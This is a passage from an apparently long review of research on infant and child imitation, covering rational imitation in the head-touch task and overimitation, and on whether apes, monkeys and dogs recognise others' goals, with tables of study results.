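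To check attention, the researchers measured how long infants watched the adult. Infants who later copied had watched for 34.4 seconds on average, compared with 34.1 for those who didn't. But this measure can't rule out distraction, because an infant staring at the blanket is also watching the adult. Ostensive signals may also work partly through attention. The review *The development of social learning* describes an experiment in which 18-month-olds copied more when such signals marked the divisions in a sequence of actions.

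### When the difference does not appear

Heimann and colleagues expected to reproduce the original effect but did not. In their first study, they tested 30 infants with an average age of 16.6 months in a laboratory, and 50% copied the head touch after a delay of about 28 minutes. In the second, they tested 33 infants with an average age of 13.3 months at home or in day care, and 42.4% copied it after about 10 minutes. In baseline tests without a demonstration, only two of 41 infants touched the lamp with their heads.

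Whether the infants had seen the adult's hands made no difference in either study. The table compares these results with those of the three experiments that found an effect.

| Experiment | Average or target age in months | Copied, hands free or visible | Copied, hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues, 2002 | 14 | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 14 | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
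| Király and colleagues, with communication | 14 | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Heimann and colleagues, laboratory | 16.6 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Heimann and colleagues, home or day care | 13.3 | 7 of 16 (44%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Small samples can't fully explain the disagreement. The last two rows combined show 46% in both conditions, with a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points on the difference. That is consistent with a modest effect, but not with the difference of about 44 points in the first three rows combined.

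The procedure may explain some of it. The adult in these studies never shivered or said that she was cold, so infants may not have understood why she was holding the blanket. But Paulus's group also left out these cues and still found that infants copied more when the adult's hands were free. Infants in the home study had already played with the lamp for at least 40 seconds, and may have settled on using their hands. Age could matter too. Gellén and Buttelmann reported in 2019 that rational imitation declines within the second year, although this wouldn't explain the result at 13 months.

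Adding up all five rows gives 60% copying with free or visible hands and 34% with occupied or covered hands. These totals are only a rough guide because they ignore differences in procedure and any unpublished failed attempts. There appears to be no meta-analysis of the head-touch task, and no large replication across laboratories like the one that tested infants' preference for helpers. That is a serious gap for such an influential experiment with only 27 infants.

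### Copying people who speak the same language

If infants copy the head touch to learn local customs, they should care who demonstrates it. In 2013 David Buttelmann and colleagues found that 14-month-olds who watched videos of the head touch copied speakers of their own language more than speakers of a foreign one. Lauren Howard and colleagues (2015) found the same with 19-month-olds on video, but not when the demonstrator was in the room.

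In *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members* (2022), Altınok, Király and Gergely tried again with live demonstrators and 48 Hungarian infants aged about 18 months. A woman told each infant a story in either Hungarian or Turkish. She then lit the lamp with her forehead three times without speaking, smiled at the infant, and left the room. Her hands were always free. A third group saw no demonstration.

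Thirteen of the 16 infants (81%) who watched the Hungarian speaker copied the head touch, compared with four of the 16 (25%) who watched the Turkish speaker. Two of the 16 who saw no demonstration also used their heads. Nine infants in the Hungarian group lit the lamp by hand and then touched it with their heads, but none in the Turkish group did.

Both women had their hands free and performed the same action, so neither efficiency nor posture explains this difference. Infants in both groups also watched almost all of the story and the demonstration. They seem to have learned what the lamp was for from either woman, because 94% of the Hungarian group and 81% of the Turkish group lit it, compared with 50% of those who had seen no demonstration. But they copied the odd way of lighting it mostly from the Hungarian speaker.

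However, each language had only one demonstrator, so infants may have responded to some other difference between the two women. The results also still conflict with Howard's live experiment. Altınok and colleagues point out that another adult who spoke the infants' own language stayed in the room during that experiment and asked, "What does this do?", which may have encouraged infants to copy the foreign speaker. Howard's group also worked in areas where people speak many languages, and had found earlier that infants in such areas are less selective.

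### Do infants consider what the adult could have done?

Paulus has a more general objection. He argues that to copy rationally, an infant must know what the adult is able to do, relate the adult's body parts to her own, and reason about what the adult could have done instead. He cites evidence that much older children struggle with all three. At 2½, children have difficulty choosing which of two people is physically able to help. When 20-month-olds were asked to put a sticker on their own body in the same place they had seen one on someone else's, they were right only about 20% of the time. After a ball had rolled out of one end of a forked tube, 3- and 4-year-olds were asked whether it could have gone anywhere else. They answered correctly in only 66% of trials, where guessing would give 50%.

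Unlike the lamp task, these tasks require a child to understand a question or an instruction and answer deliberately, and she may fail for those reasons. In looking-time experiments, infants respond to whether a barrier makes a jump necessary long before they could answer a question about it. Any infant who copies a head touch has somehow matched the adult's head to her own, so the second requirement isn't specific to rational imitation.

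He also complains that the principle of rational action names infants' ability to judge efficiency without explaining how they do it. Inverse planning partly answers this by showing how an observer could calculate such a judgement, but the model's fit to adults' ratings is no evidence that a 14-month-old does any such calculation.

It's well established that infants from about a year old copy selectively. They reproduce an odd action that they would rarely try on their own, often after finding an easier way, and they do so more after some demonstrations than others. Researchers still disagree about whether infants reason about the demonstrator's options. Zmyj's experiment with tied hands comes closest to settling this, because it doesn't need a blanket and the demonstrator's hands stay on the table even when tied. But tied hands are also a strange sight, so researchers would need to let infants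 get used to them first, as Beisert's group did with the blanket, and then see whether the infants still copied less.

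## Why children copy unnecessary steps

When one-year-olds imitate an adult, they leave out many of the adult's accidental actions, and 18-month-olds complete actions that the adult failed to finish. Preschoolers are even better at working out goals, yet they overimitate. If an adult taps the side of a box before opening it, many 4-year-olds will tap it too, even when they can see that tapping has no effect.

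In *‘Over-imitation’* (2019), a review of 54 studies, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues use the term only for copying extra steps that the observer can see are unnecessary. Copying someone who lights a lamp with their forehead doesn't qualify, because the forehead does light the lamp. Copying every step performed on a box whose workings are hidden doesn't qualify either, since any of the steps might matter.

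### An opaque box and a transparent one

The experiment that started this research was mainly about chimpanzees, which had imitated in some earlier studies and emulated in others. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) suspected that the difference depended on how much of an action's effect the animals could see.

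The experiment used two boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other transparent. Each had a hole in the top, covered by a bolt, and a hole in the front, covered by a small door. A tube behind the door held a piece of food. The demonstrator hit the bolt with a metal tool, removed it and pushed the tool into the top hole, where it struck a barrier. She then opened the door and used the tool to pull out the food. Her actions at the top did nothing to help her get the food, but only the transparent box let observers see this. The food tube was opaque in both boxes, so observers couldn't use the sight of the food as a guide.

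Twelve chimpanzees aged 2 to 6 at a sanctuary in Uganda had three tries with one box and then three with the other. Sixteen children aged 3 and 4 did the same to win a sticker. The table shows how often they put the tool in the useless top hole, as a median percentage of all the times they put it in either hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59 | 6 |
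| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8 | 0 |
| Children, opaque box first | 71 | 80 |
| Children, transparent box first | 80 | 75 |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step involving the top hole, then almost stopped once they could see the barrier in the transparent box. Those that started with the transparent box ignored the top hole and mostly kept ignoring it when given the opaque box, as if they remembered what was inside. In two further tests, the chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that would miss it or hit a barrier. They probably understood why the top hole was useless.

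The children used the top hole about equally often with both boxes. Horner and Whiten had tried to remove any pressure to copy. Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter that the game was about copying her, so in the main experiment she told each child to do whatever seemed necessary and left the room. After getting the sticker, children typically put the bolt and door back before calling her, which hid what they had done.

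The study tested only six chimpanzees in each order, and the demonstrator was human, so only the children were copying their own species. But the chimpanzees did copy her when they couldn't see inside the box, and they tended to open the door the way she had. A general inability to imitate therefore can't explain why they left out the useless step. Later tests with bonobos also found no overimitation.

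### Do children think the step is necessary?

Perhaps children copy unnecessary steps because they believe the steps are needed. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, proposed that when an adult deliberately acts on an unfamiliar object, children automatically treat every action as part of how the object works. This would usually serve them well, because they grow up among devices whose workings they can't see. But whenever an adult did something pointless, they would wrongly believe it was needed and be unable to leave it out even if they tried.

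Lyons and colleagues tested this by first training children to spot unnecessary actions. The experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers, usually adding an unnecessary action, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He asked which actions were necessary and praised correct answers. Sixty-three children aged 3 to 5 then watched him take a toy turtle out of unfamiliar, largely transparent objects, again with an unnecessary action. He told them they could get the turtle however they wanted, and left.

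Training children to spot useless steps seems to have done little to stop them copying those steps. For one object, the odds that a child would operate the useless part were 147 times as high after a demonstration as without one. For the other two objects, they were 22 and 5 times as high. Children who had been best at spotting useless steps in training copied them just as often as the rest. Children who had seen no demonstration rarely touched the useless parts, so the objects weren't too hard to understand.

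The experimenter then announced that the study was over and gave the child a prize. Before they left, he pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check while he hurried to prepare for the next participant. This gave children a practical reason to be quick. With two of the objects, they performed the useless step about as often as before. With the third, they performed it less often, but still about four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration.

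The experimenter warned another 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra", as he had with the feather, and told them to do only what they had to. They copied the useless step about as often as children who had not been warned. With so few children, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in copying, but if children copied simply because they wanted to obey the experimenter, the warning should have caused a large drop.

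The best test of the causal explanation used the same children. The experimenter performed a useless action on one half of an object and took the turtle out of the other half. If a connector joined the halves, children often copied the useless action. If a gap separated the halves, children performed the action no more than those who had seen no demonstration. Even young infants expect one object to move another only by touching it, so Lyons and colleagues concluded that children don't copy a step when they can't believe it works. However, the gap may also have made the useless action look like a separate activity, unrelated to getting the turtle.

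The warning is less decisive than it seems, because a child could ignore it without being wrong about how the object works. If she thinks tapping is the proper way to open this object, she won't consider tapping silly.

Other results are hard to explain by mistaken beliefs. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (2014) used familiar objects that demanded little causal reasoning, yet 62% of the children copied at least one unnecessary action, and older children did so more. The children who copied an action later rated it as more irrational than those who had left it out did. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (2012) notes that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do, although adults should be harder to fool.

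Speidel (2020) reports an experiment in which preschoolers watched a video of a puzzle box being opened in two efficient steps, and copied it. They then watched a four-step version and copied the unnecessary steps too. The children had already seen that the short method worked, so to believe the extra steps were necessary, they would have had to abandon a correct belief about the box because an adult in a video added steps.

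Causal confusion may still contribute. If a demonstrator uses the same tool for a useless step and then a useful one, as in Horner and Whiten's experiment, the tool's success in the useful step may make the useless step look useful too. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) describes an earlier finding that children copied the useless step less when the demonstrator used a different tool for each step.

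### Do children think there is a rule?

Children may know that the step does nothing to the box and still think they should do it. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out that such a belief would apply to other people too, so anyone who left the step out would be making a mistake.

In a 2012 study by Ben Kenward, preschoolers and a puppet watched an adult perform a task with an unnecessary step. When the puppet left out the step, most of the children protested, and some told it what it should have done. They protested even after the puppet had reached the goal. A child who thought the step was causally necessary should have been surprised that the puppet succeeded, but would have had little reason to correct it afterwards.

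Children also copy unnecessary actions more when an adult's language presents them as a convention than when it presents them as a way to get something. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) reviews studies that found this in 3- to 6-year-olds. The actions had the same physical effect in both cases, so the difference supports the norm account over a purely causal one.

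A rule can apply even when nobody is watching, which would explain why children overimitate alone and after an experiment has supposedly ended. It would also explain why training them to spot useless steps makes little difference, since many conventions have no practical use either. But children's protests when a puppet does things differently don't prove that a rule caused their own copying. A child might copy for some other reason and then object to the puppet's behaviour.

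Rizvanović and colleagues expected children to copy a useless step more if two adults coordinated to perform it, because joint action might make the step look like a shared convention. They tested 101 children aged 3 to 6 with a box that one or two people could operate. Children copied the inefficient method at similar rates after individual and joint demonstrations, with no significant difference between the two, so overimitation extends to joint actions.

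### Do children copy to be liked?

According to the affiliation account, children copy useless steps to show that they are like the demonstrator or want to belong to the same group. Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank (2011) tested this in a study that Rizvanović and colleagues summarise. Children aged 4 and 5 watched one adult open a box efficiently and another open it inefficiently. They were more likely to use the inefficient method when the adult who had shown it stayed in the room, and more often used the efficient one when they were alone. Every child had seen the same two methods, so a mistaken belief about the box can't explain why their choice depended on who was there.

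Dragon and Poulin-Dubois (2025) review other evidence that supports the same conclusion in *I wanna be like you*. Preschoolers overimitated more when the demonstrator belonged to their "team". In one study, 5- and 6-year-olds copied more accurately after members of their own group had excluded them from a game. In another, a barrier blocked 5-year-olds' view of the experimenter. The children performed the action above the barrier so that she could see them, which often made their copy less accurate.

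People overimitate even when they have nobody to impress. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) reports high rates among children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the demonstrator. The researchers thought social theories could not readily explain this. They considered the possibility that people copy everything at first and drop unnecessary steps as they gain experience.

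Children may become more selective about whom they copy once they know more than one way to do a task. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally at first, but preferred the kind demonstrator's method once they knew several solutions. Affiliation may therefore have more effect on which known method a child uses than on whether the child copies an unfamiliar one.

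Dragon and Poulin-Dubois tested the affiliation account by measuring infants' wish to affiliate separately from their copying. An experimenter showed infants aged 16 to 21 months how to open three boxes, each time adding a useless action such as tapping the lid or lifting the box. In another task, the infants watched a woman and a robot on a screen hold up identical toys, then chose which of the two toys to take. If copying reflects a general preference for one's own group, infants who preferred the woman's toy should have copied more of the useless actions.

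Infants' preference for the woman's toy was not reliably correlated with their copying of useless actions (the correlation was −0.12 across 58 infants). On average, the infants took the woman's toy only about half the time, so the task may not have measured a preference for humans. They also copied few useless actions: 29 of 71 infants copied at least one, and the average was about 16% of those shown. A weak measure of affiliation is unlikely to correlate with a behaviour that has barely begun at this age, whatever causes overimitation later. The experiment therefore does not support the affiliation account, but it is not strong evidence against it.

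### Audience, authority and culture

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much children overimitate. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that a child may copy everything to show that she was paying attention, and that a playful setting gives her little reason to be efficient. Horner and Whiten's pilot children seem to have reasoned this way. But they copied whether or not the demonstrator was in the room, and even when the demonstrator was a glove puppet, so an audience can increase copying but isn't necessary for it.

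The demonstrator's standing matters too. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, note that Western participants overimitate less when the demonstrator is their own age or younger. They attribute this to the deference Western children owe older people. Children may also copy more selectively after seeing several adults do a task than after seeing only one, according to research described by Bower (2018) in *Kids are selective imitators, not extreme copycats*.

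If deference and convention drive overimitation, it should vary between societies, but the first comparisons found little variation. San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal Australian children copied useless steps about as much as children in Brisbane, and some researchers called overimitation a universal human trait. Berl and Hewlett thought this was premature, because the San and Aboriginal communities had long been in close contact with Western societies.

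Researchers in the Central African Republic tested the Aka, who live mainly by hunting and gathering, and the Ngandu, who farm nearby. A man from the participant's own community demonstrated three times how to get a reward from a transparent box, using four useless steps and two useful ones. Of the 15 Aka children who then got the reward, nine left out all the useless steps, compared with two of the 13 successful Ngandu children. Among Aka adults, 11% left them all out. In earlier experiments with similar boxes in the United Kingdom, no children of about the same age had left out all the useless steps.

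Berl and Hewlett suggest that Aka children defer less to adults because their society values equality and autonomy. The Ngandu emphasise respect for elders, and their children go to school. The researchers had originally trained a Ngandu man to demonstrate to the Aka as well, but many Aka children, especially girls, declined to take part out of deference to him. Aka children may also mostly handle objects whose workings are visible, so they have less need to copy blindly.

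These groups are too small to show which explanation is right. The two groups of children didn't differ reliably in the raw number of useless actions, only in some of the other measures. Aka adults copied much more than Aka children, so the difference is in when people overimitate, not whether they can. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois call the cultural differences found so far slight, which fits most of the comparisons but not the Aka children.

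### When the movement is the goal

Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, question the assumption, shared by the explanations so far, that the demonstrator's goal was to get the prize and the useless step was extra. People often move with no outside result in mind, as when they dance or perform a ritual. An observer who sees somebody deliberately do something inefficient could conclude that the movement was itself a goal.

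They tested this with adults recruited online. In the first experiment, 128 people watched an animated character called Tim jump, move to one side, return, jump and move to the other side. Some saw him do this in an empty space, while others saw the same movements with coloured balls and boxes added, so that he seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. Participants said what Tim's intention was, then saw his next move and said whether they had expected it. Continuing the left–right pattern would have put the next ball in the wrong box, so their answers could show whether they thought he cared about the pattern or the sorting.

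In three experiments, Schachner and Carey varied whether movements were efficient and whether they looked intentional. People inferred that the movement itself was the goal only when it looked intentional and was not an efficient way to achieve anything else.

Inverse planning explains why observers would infer that a movement is itself a goal only as a last resort. A person could want to make countless movements, so each one has a very low prior. Suppose a man taps a box and then takes a toy out of it. An observer gives a prior of 0.8 to his wanting only the toy, and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among 20 goals that each add a different movement. "Get the toy *and* tap the box" therefore has a prior of 0.01, and someone with that goal always taps.

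If the box is opaque, tapping might help to release the toy, so a man who only wants the toy might tap half the time. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for "just the toy" and 0.01 for "toy and tapping", so the posterior for the tapping goal is about 2%. If the box is transparent and the tap visibly does nothing, a man who only wants the toy might tap only one time in a thousand. The products are then 0.0008 and 0.01, and the posterior for the tapping goal is about 93%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how seeing that a step is useless can make it more likely that the demonstrator wanted to do it.

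This could explain why transparency made so little difference to Horner and Whiten's children. They had reason to copy the step on the opaque box because it might work, and on the transparent box because it might be part of what the demonstrator was trying to do. It would also explain why 3-year-olds in an experiment by Want and Harris left out irrelevant actions that the demonstrator had followed with "Oops", since children who see an action as an accident don't need a goal to explain it.

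Schachner and Carey therefore suggest that overimitation is a kind of emulation, in which the child infers a goal that includes the useless step and then achieves it. A finding from Lyons and colleagues' experiments fits this well. The experimenter used an awkward handle on top of a metal basket to turn it, although turning it did nothing to free the turtle. Of the children who copied the turn, 78% found an easier way to do it, treating the turn as a goal and choosing an efficient way to achieve it.

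The results for the object with a gap between its halves are harder to explain this way, because children rarely copied the deliberate action on the separate object, even though it could still be a goal. Schachner and Carey also tested adults judging an animation, so their results show that people can make the inference, but not that it causes children to copy. Recognising somebody's goal also doesn't give a child a reason to adopt it. She may adopt it because she wants to be like the demonstrator, or because she thinks everyone ought to do it, as in the natural pedagogy account of the head touch.

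An observer who uses efficiency to decide *what to imitate* will drop any step that doesn't contribute to the physical result. At a dinner, a guest following this rule would skip clinking glasses because it does nothing for the drink, even though it is the point of a toast. The guest can use efficiency to identify steps that need another explanation, but to find out which of those steps matter, the guest has to watch whether everyone at the table clinks glasses, whether they wait for each other, and whether anyone objects when somebody just drinks.

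## What apes, monkeys and dogs recognise and copy

Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees stopped copying a step once they could see that it did nothing, while children kept copying it. The chimpanzees may have understood the demonstrator's goal but had no interest in her method, so this difference does not necessarily mean that they understood less about her than the children did.

Recognising a goal and copying the means are separate abilities. A chimpanzee who sees that a person is trying to open a box may open it in her own way, and a dog may repeat an odd thing its owner did without knowing what the owner wanted. To tell the two abilities apart, researchers need tests of recognition that don't require copying, and tests of copying in which knowing the goal would change what the animal copies.

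### Apes and other people's goals

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff showed a language-trained chimpanzee pictures of people with problems, such as a door they couldn't open, and let her choose among pictures of possible solutions, such as a key. She did reasonably well, but she was only one animal and may just have linked keys with doors. In a later experiment by Daniel Povinelli's group, chimpanzees showed no preference between a person who had accidentally spilled their juice and one who had deliberately poured it on the floor. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call concluded in 1997 that there was no solid evidence that nonhuman primates understand the intentions of others.

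Tomasello has since changed his mind. In *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022), he describes a general consensus that great apes understand others as agents who act on goals and on what they perceive. Some of the evidence comes from a 2004 study in which Call and colleagues gave 12 zoo chimpanzees the test of unwilling and unable adults that Behne's team used with infants. A person who had been handing the chimpanzees fruit through a hole in a panel sometimes kept it and teased them with it, ate it himself or just sat staring at it. The researchers matched each of these refusals with two failures in which the food and the person's gaze moved in much the same way. For example, he clumsily dropped the food or couldn't get it through a hole that was too small.

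The chimpanzees were generally more patient with the person who was trying, but the individual measures in *Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) were less consistent. Chimpanzees begged and protested more at teasing than at a blocked hole, but not reliably more than at clumsiness. They left sooner after teasing than after clumsiness, but not reliably sooner than when the hole was blocked. A study of 12 animals could easily miss real differences, so the missing contrasts are only weak evidence that the chimpanzees responded alike in those conditions. Still, the case depends on the overall pattern rather than on any single measure.

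Other researchers have since reported that six capuchin monkeys, 21 horses, 15 Tonkean macaques and three African grey parrots also reacted differently to unwilling and unable people. The macaques and parrots saw only teasing and a blocked opening, so they could have told the two apart by the obstacle without considering what the person wanted.

In all these experiments the person behaved differently when he was unwilling, so the animals may have been responding to his behaviour and not his goal. David Buttelmann and colleagues addressed this by keeping the crucial action the same and changing only what came before it. In one experiment, apes watched a person twirl a piece of metal on top of a box they knew contained food. Some had earlier seen him handle the locks on other boxes, open them and hand over the food inside. The others had seen him handle the locks without opening anything, then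 take food from his pocket. The first group waited longer for him to finish, as if they thought he was trying to open the box.

In the second experiment, a person who had been feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards a distant bucket of food. The chimpanzees usually rushed to the bucket ahead of him. They stayed put longer if a call had just come over a walkie-talkie in that direction, or if somebody had thrown him a clipboard that landed short. Tomasello takes this as evidence that they thought he was getting up for the walkie-talkie or clipboard.

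These experiments show that the apes weren't reacting to the person's movements alone, but they don't rule out learning. An ape could have learned from the earlier boxes that fiddling with a lock comes before food from a box. The clipboard is harder to explain this way, although an unexpected noise or a flying object might also make a chimpanzee hesitate.

Apes also learn from people's failed attempts. All four great ape species worked out which of two plastic eggs held food when a person banged or bit one without managing to open it and handled the other while showing no interest. They had no preference when they knew that both eggs were empty, so the banging alone didn't attract them. Chimpanzees have also helped people and other chimpanzees who were struggling to reach an object or open a door. None of these results is decisive alone, but explaining them all by learned cues would require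 a different cue for each. Tomasello took part in many of the experiments he reviews, so independent laboratories should repeat more of them.

### Looking ahead to the goal

In 2014 Fumihiro Kano and Call used eye tracking to test whether apes predict where a reach will end. The apes watched videos of a hand reaching three times for the same one of two objects. The objects then swapped places, and the hand stopped midway between them. The apes tended to look at the object the hand had taken before, in its new place, but they did not do this when a mechanical claw replaced the hand.

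Infants have given mixed results in this kind of test, with several laboratories finding that they anticipated the old path instead of the old object. The apes' result may be just as sensitive to the procedure. But the apes looked before the hand had gone to either object, so their gaze shows a prediction, unlike total looking time after the event.

The evidence on monkeys is more limited. According to *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs* (Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai, 2026), common marmosets treated the actions of a person, another marmoset and a monkey-like robot as goal-directed, but not those of inanimate objects. The robot looked like an animal, so the experiments don't show whether the marmosets relied on its body or its movement.

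### Dogs and the person who drops the sausage

Dogs spend their lives watching people but can't perform many of the actions they see. They follow human pointing better than chimpanzees do. Researchers have long disagreed about whether dogs understand what people are trying to do or have just learned what usually happens next.

In *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (2021), Schünemann, Keller and colleagues gave 51 pet dogs a version of the unwilling-or-unable test. A woman first passed food through a gap between two transparent walls, then stopped giving it. She either snatched it back with a "ha-ha!", dropped it with an "oops!", or found the gap closed and said "oh!". Each time, the food ended up on the floor on her side, where the dog could get it by walking round the wall.

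The researchers expected dogs to hesitate if the woman didn't mean them to have the food. On average, 43% of a dog's total waiting time was in the unwilling condition, 32% was when she was clumsy and 25% was when the gap was closed. Dogs also sat or lay down mostly when she was unwilling, perhaps to appease her or because this had earned them food before.

The experimenter's tone of voice is a problem, because a dog may have learned that "oops" means food on the floor. She also knew which condition she was performing. Völter and colleagues tested 48 dogs in a stricter version without the words, in which the experimenter wore a mask and kept a neutral face. The dogs couldn't get round the barrier, so they now predicted that the dogs would *leave* sooner if she was unwilling. Eight cameras tracked each dog's head and tail in three dimensions, so the result depended less on human judgement of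 the dogs' behaviour.

As predicted, dogs spent more time away from the experimenter when she teased them than when she dropped the food. They also looked away more, visited their owners more and wandered over more of the room. The tracking data matched the human scores, but tracking can't correct for anything the experimenter did differently between the two conditions.

The blocked condition didn't fit so well. When a panel covered the holes, the experimenter was trying to feed the dogs, yet they spent even more time away than when she teased them. If they had responded only to her willingness, they should have stayed. Many went to the side of the enclosure, where there was only wire mesh. The dogs in the 2021 experiment had also gone round the wall soonest when the gap was closed. In both cases they may have been looking for another way to the food, which wouldn't be evidence either way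 about whether they knew what the experimenter wanted.

The important comparison is therefore between teasing and clumsiness. In a second experiment with another 48 dogs, the researchers made the teasing movement look more like the dropping movement, and the dogs still spent longer away from the teaser. This time a different woman played each part, so the researchers could test whether the dogs would prefer the clumsy one afterwards. The dogs showed no such preference. Of the 47 that approached either woman, 47% went to the clumsy one first, and when the women pointed at different bowls, the dogs chose the clumsy woman's bowl in 46% of trials.

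Both women had given the dogs the same amount of food in between, so a dog had little practical reason to prefer either. Still, the dogs showed no sign of judging the person beyond the action in front of them. Dogs distinguish teasing from clumsiness, a result now found in three samples. It is still unclear whether they do so by recognising an intention or by knowing that food snatched backwards seldom arrives.

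### The old object or the old place

Three groups have given dogs versions of Woodward's test, and each got a different result. In the test, an actor repeatedly goes to one of two objects, and then the objects swap places.

In 2014 Sarah Marshall-Pescini and colleagues had dogs watch a person approach and touch one of two objects until the dogs' interest declined. On average over three test trials, the dogs looked longer when the person then went to the other object than when she took a new route to the same one. They showed no such difference when the person was replaced by a black box, which an experimenter behind a curtain moved with a long stick. Woodward found the same pattern in infants, using a hand and a rod, though the dogs didn't show it in the first test trial alone.

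Lonardo, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *Do dogs preferentially encode the identity of the target object*, used eye tracking instead. They trained dogs to rest their heads on a chinrest and showed 13 of them Kano and Call's videos of the hand and the claw. The dogs didn't look ahead to the old object, but tended to look at whichever object was higher on the screen.

A second experiment with 19 dogs, including 11 from the first, used slower videos with the objects side by side. A woman kicked one object, or a box bumped into it, three times before the objects swapped places. When the woman was the actor, only 11 dogs looked at either object before she moved. Three looked first at the old object and eight at the old place, but these were too few dogs to tell a preference from chance. The dogs' pupils grew larger when either actor took a new path to the old object than when it went to a new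 object in the old place. The researchers treat a larger pupil as a sign of surprise, so the dogs seem to have expected the actor to go to the same place.

An earlier experiment makes this believable. Dogs that could match either the object a demonstrator had used or its location preferred to match the location. But the pupil result is weak evidence. The dogs' looking times didn't show the same expectation, and the seven teams who analysed infants' pupils in a similar test disagreed about what they had found.

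Gedai and colleagues tested 80 dogs with live actors, in four groups of 20. One group watched a woman. The other three watched a remote-controlled car or a small rolling robot, which the researchers introduced differently to each group. One group first saw it come when a person called it, stay on command and accept petting. Another saw it start by itself, speed up and slow down. The control group saw it pass at a constant speed between two screens, so they couldn't see what had started or stopped it. Each actor then approached the same object about ten times, after which the experimenter swapped the objects.

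Before the actor turned towards either object, dogs in all four groups looked longer at the old one. They also looked longer at the old object if the actor then went to the other one.

| | Marshall-Pescini and colleagues | Lonardo and colleagues, second experiment | Gedai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What dogs watched | Live actors | Videos | Live actors |
| Approaches before the swap | Until interest declined, typically nine | Three | About ten |
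| What they seemed to expect of a person | The old object | The old place, judging by pupils | The old object |
| What they seemed to expect of a moving thing | No clear expectation | The old place, judging by pupils | The old object, even for the control |

The dogs that expected the old object had seen many more approaches, and had seen them live. The dogs in the eye-tracking experiment saw three repetitions on video, and they may have needed more or had trouble with the video. Lonardo and colleagues also suggest that dogs may not anticipate grasping and kicking because they can't do either. Motor experience can't be the whole explanation, since dogs can't roll like a car.

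### What the control object leaves open

The control object was supposed to have no goal, yet the dogs expected it to return to the old object. Gedai and colleagues plausibly suggest that the dogs may have come to see it as an agent. The screens hid how it started and stopped only in the introduction. During the ten approaches, the dogs saw it set off from rest and change direction with nothing pushing it. If so, the dogs saw all four actors as agents, and the experiment lacked a control.

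Alternatively, dogs may attribute goals to anything that keeps going to the same object, whether or not it looks alive. Infants sometimes attribute goals to a circle that a rod has set in motion, so this wouldn't be unique to dogs.

A third explanation does not require dogs to infer goals. After seeing a moving object approach a watering can ten times, a dog may have learned to associate the two. It would then look at the can before the object turned, and look back at the can when the object went elsewhere. If dogs expected some actor to keep to its old path, that would count against this explanation, as the rod did with infants, but the experiment had no such actor. Gedai and colleagues recommend using a control object that dogs can see someone push.

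It would also help to put an obstacle in the actor's way, as the 1995 experiment with infants did, because none of the three dog experiments tested whether dogs expect a mover to take the efficient route to its goal. The dog experiments show that dogs can learn where somebody tends to go and, under some conditions, which object they go to, but this falls well short of the teleological stance.

### Human-reared chimpanzees and unusual means

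Apes raised by people give the most direct evidence that recognising a goal can affect what an animal copies. Three young human-reared chimpanzees copied what a person was trying to do when he failed, and copied his deliberate actions more than his accidental ones. Toddlers do the same in the versions of these tests that Meltzoff and Carpenter's group designed.

In 2007 Buttelmann and colleagues gave human-reared chimpanzees a test based on the head-touch experiment. A person operated things with an unusual part of his body, for example turning on a light with his foot, while his hands were either free or occupied. The chimpanzees copied the unusual method more often when his hands had been free, as infants had in the original experiment.

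Tomasello concludes that the chimpanzees understood why the person chose his method, and so understood his intention as well as his goal. The alternative explanations for the infants' behaviour are possible here too, though. Buttelmann's group kept the object that occupied the demonstrator's hands in view in both conditions, but a chimpanzee might still have found him more distracting when his hands were full.

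A later experiment tested apes of all four species that had grown up with their mothers. The apes watched a person choose a tool, either freely or when another tool was out of reach, and then chose one themselves. Only the orangutans took account of whether the person's choice had been free. The apes had to choose which tool to use, not how to move, so the difference from the 2007 result could be due to the task as well as to rearing.

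Apes without that upbringing seldom copy new movements. In 2012 Claudio Tennie, Call and Tomasello had a trained chimpanzee perform actions for a reward in front of untrained ones. There was no apparatus whose parts could reveal what to do, so the observers had to copy the action itself. Only one observer copied an action that chimpanzees already perform, and none copied a new one. The demonstrator was a chimpanzee, so the difficulty of matching a human body can't explain the failure.

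Apes can still learn from each other. An ape that sees which part of a box opens can open it in its own way, and Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees copied a tool action when they couldn't see its effect. But apes seem interested in the movement mainly when it might help them learn something about the object.

### The dog with a ball in her mouth

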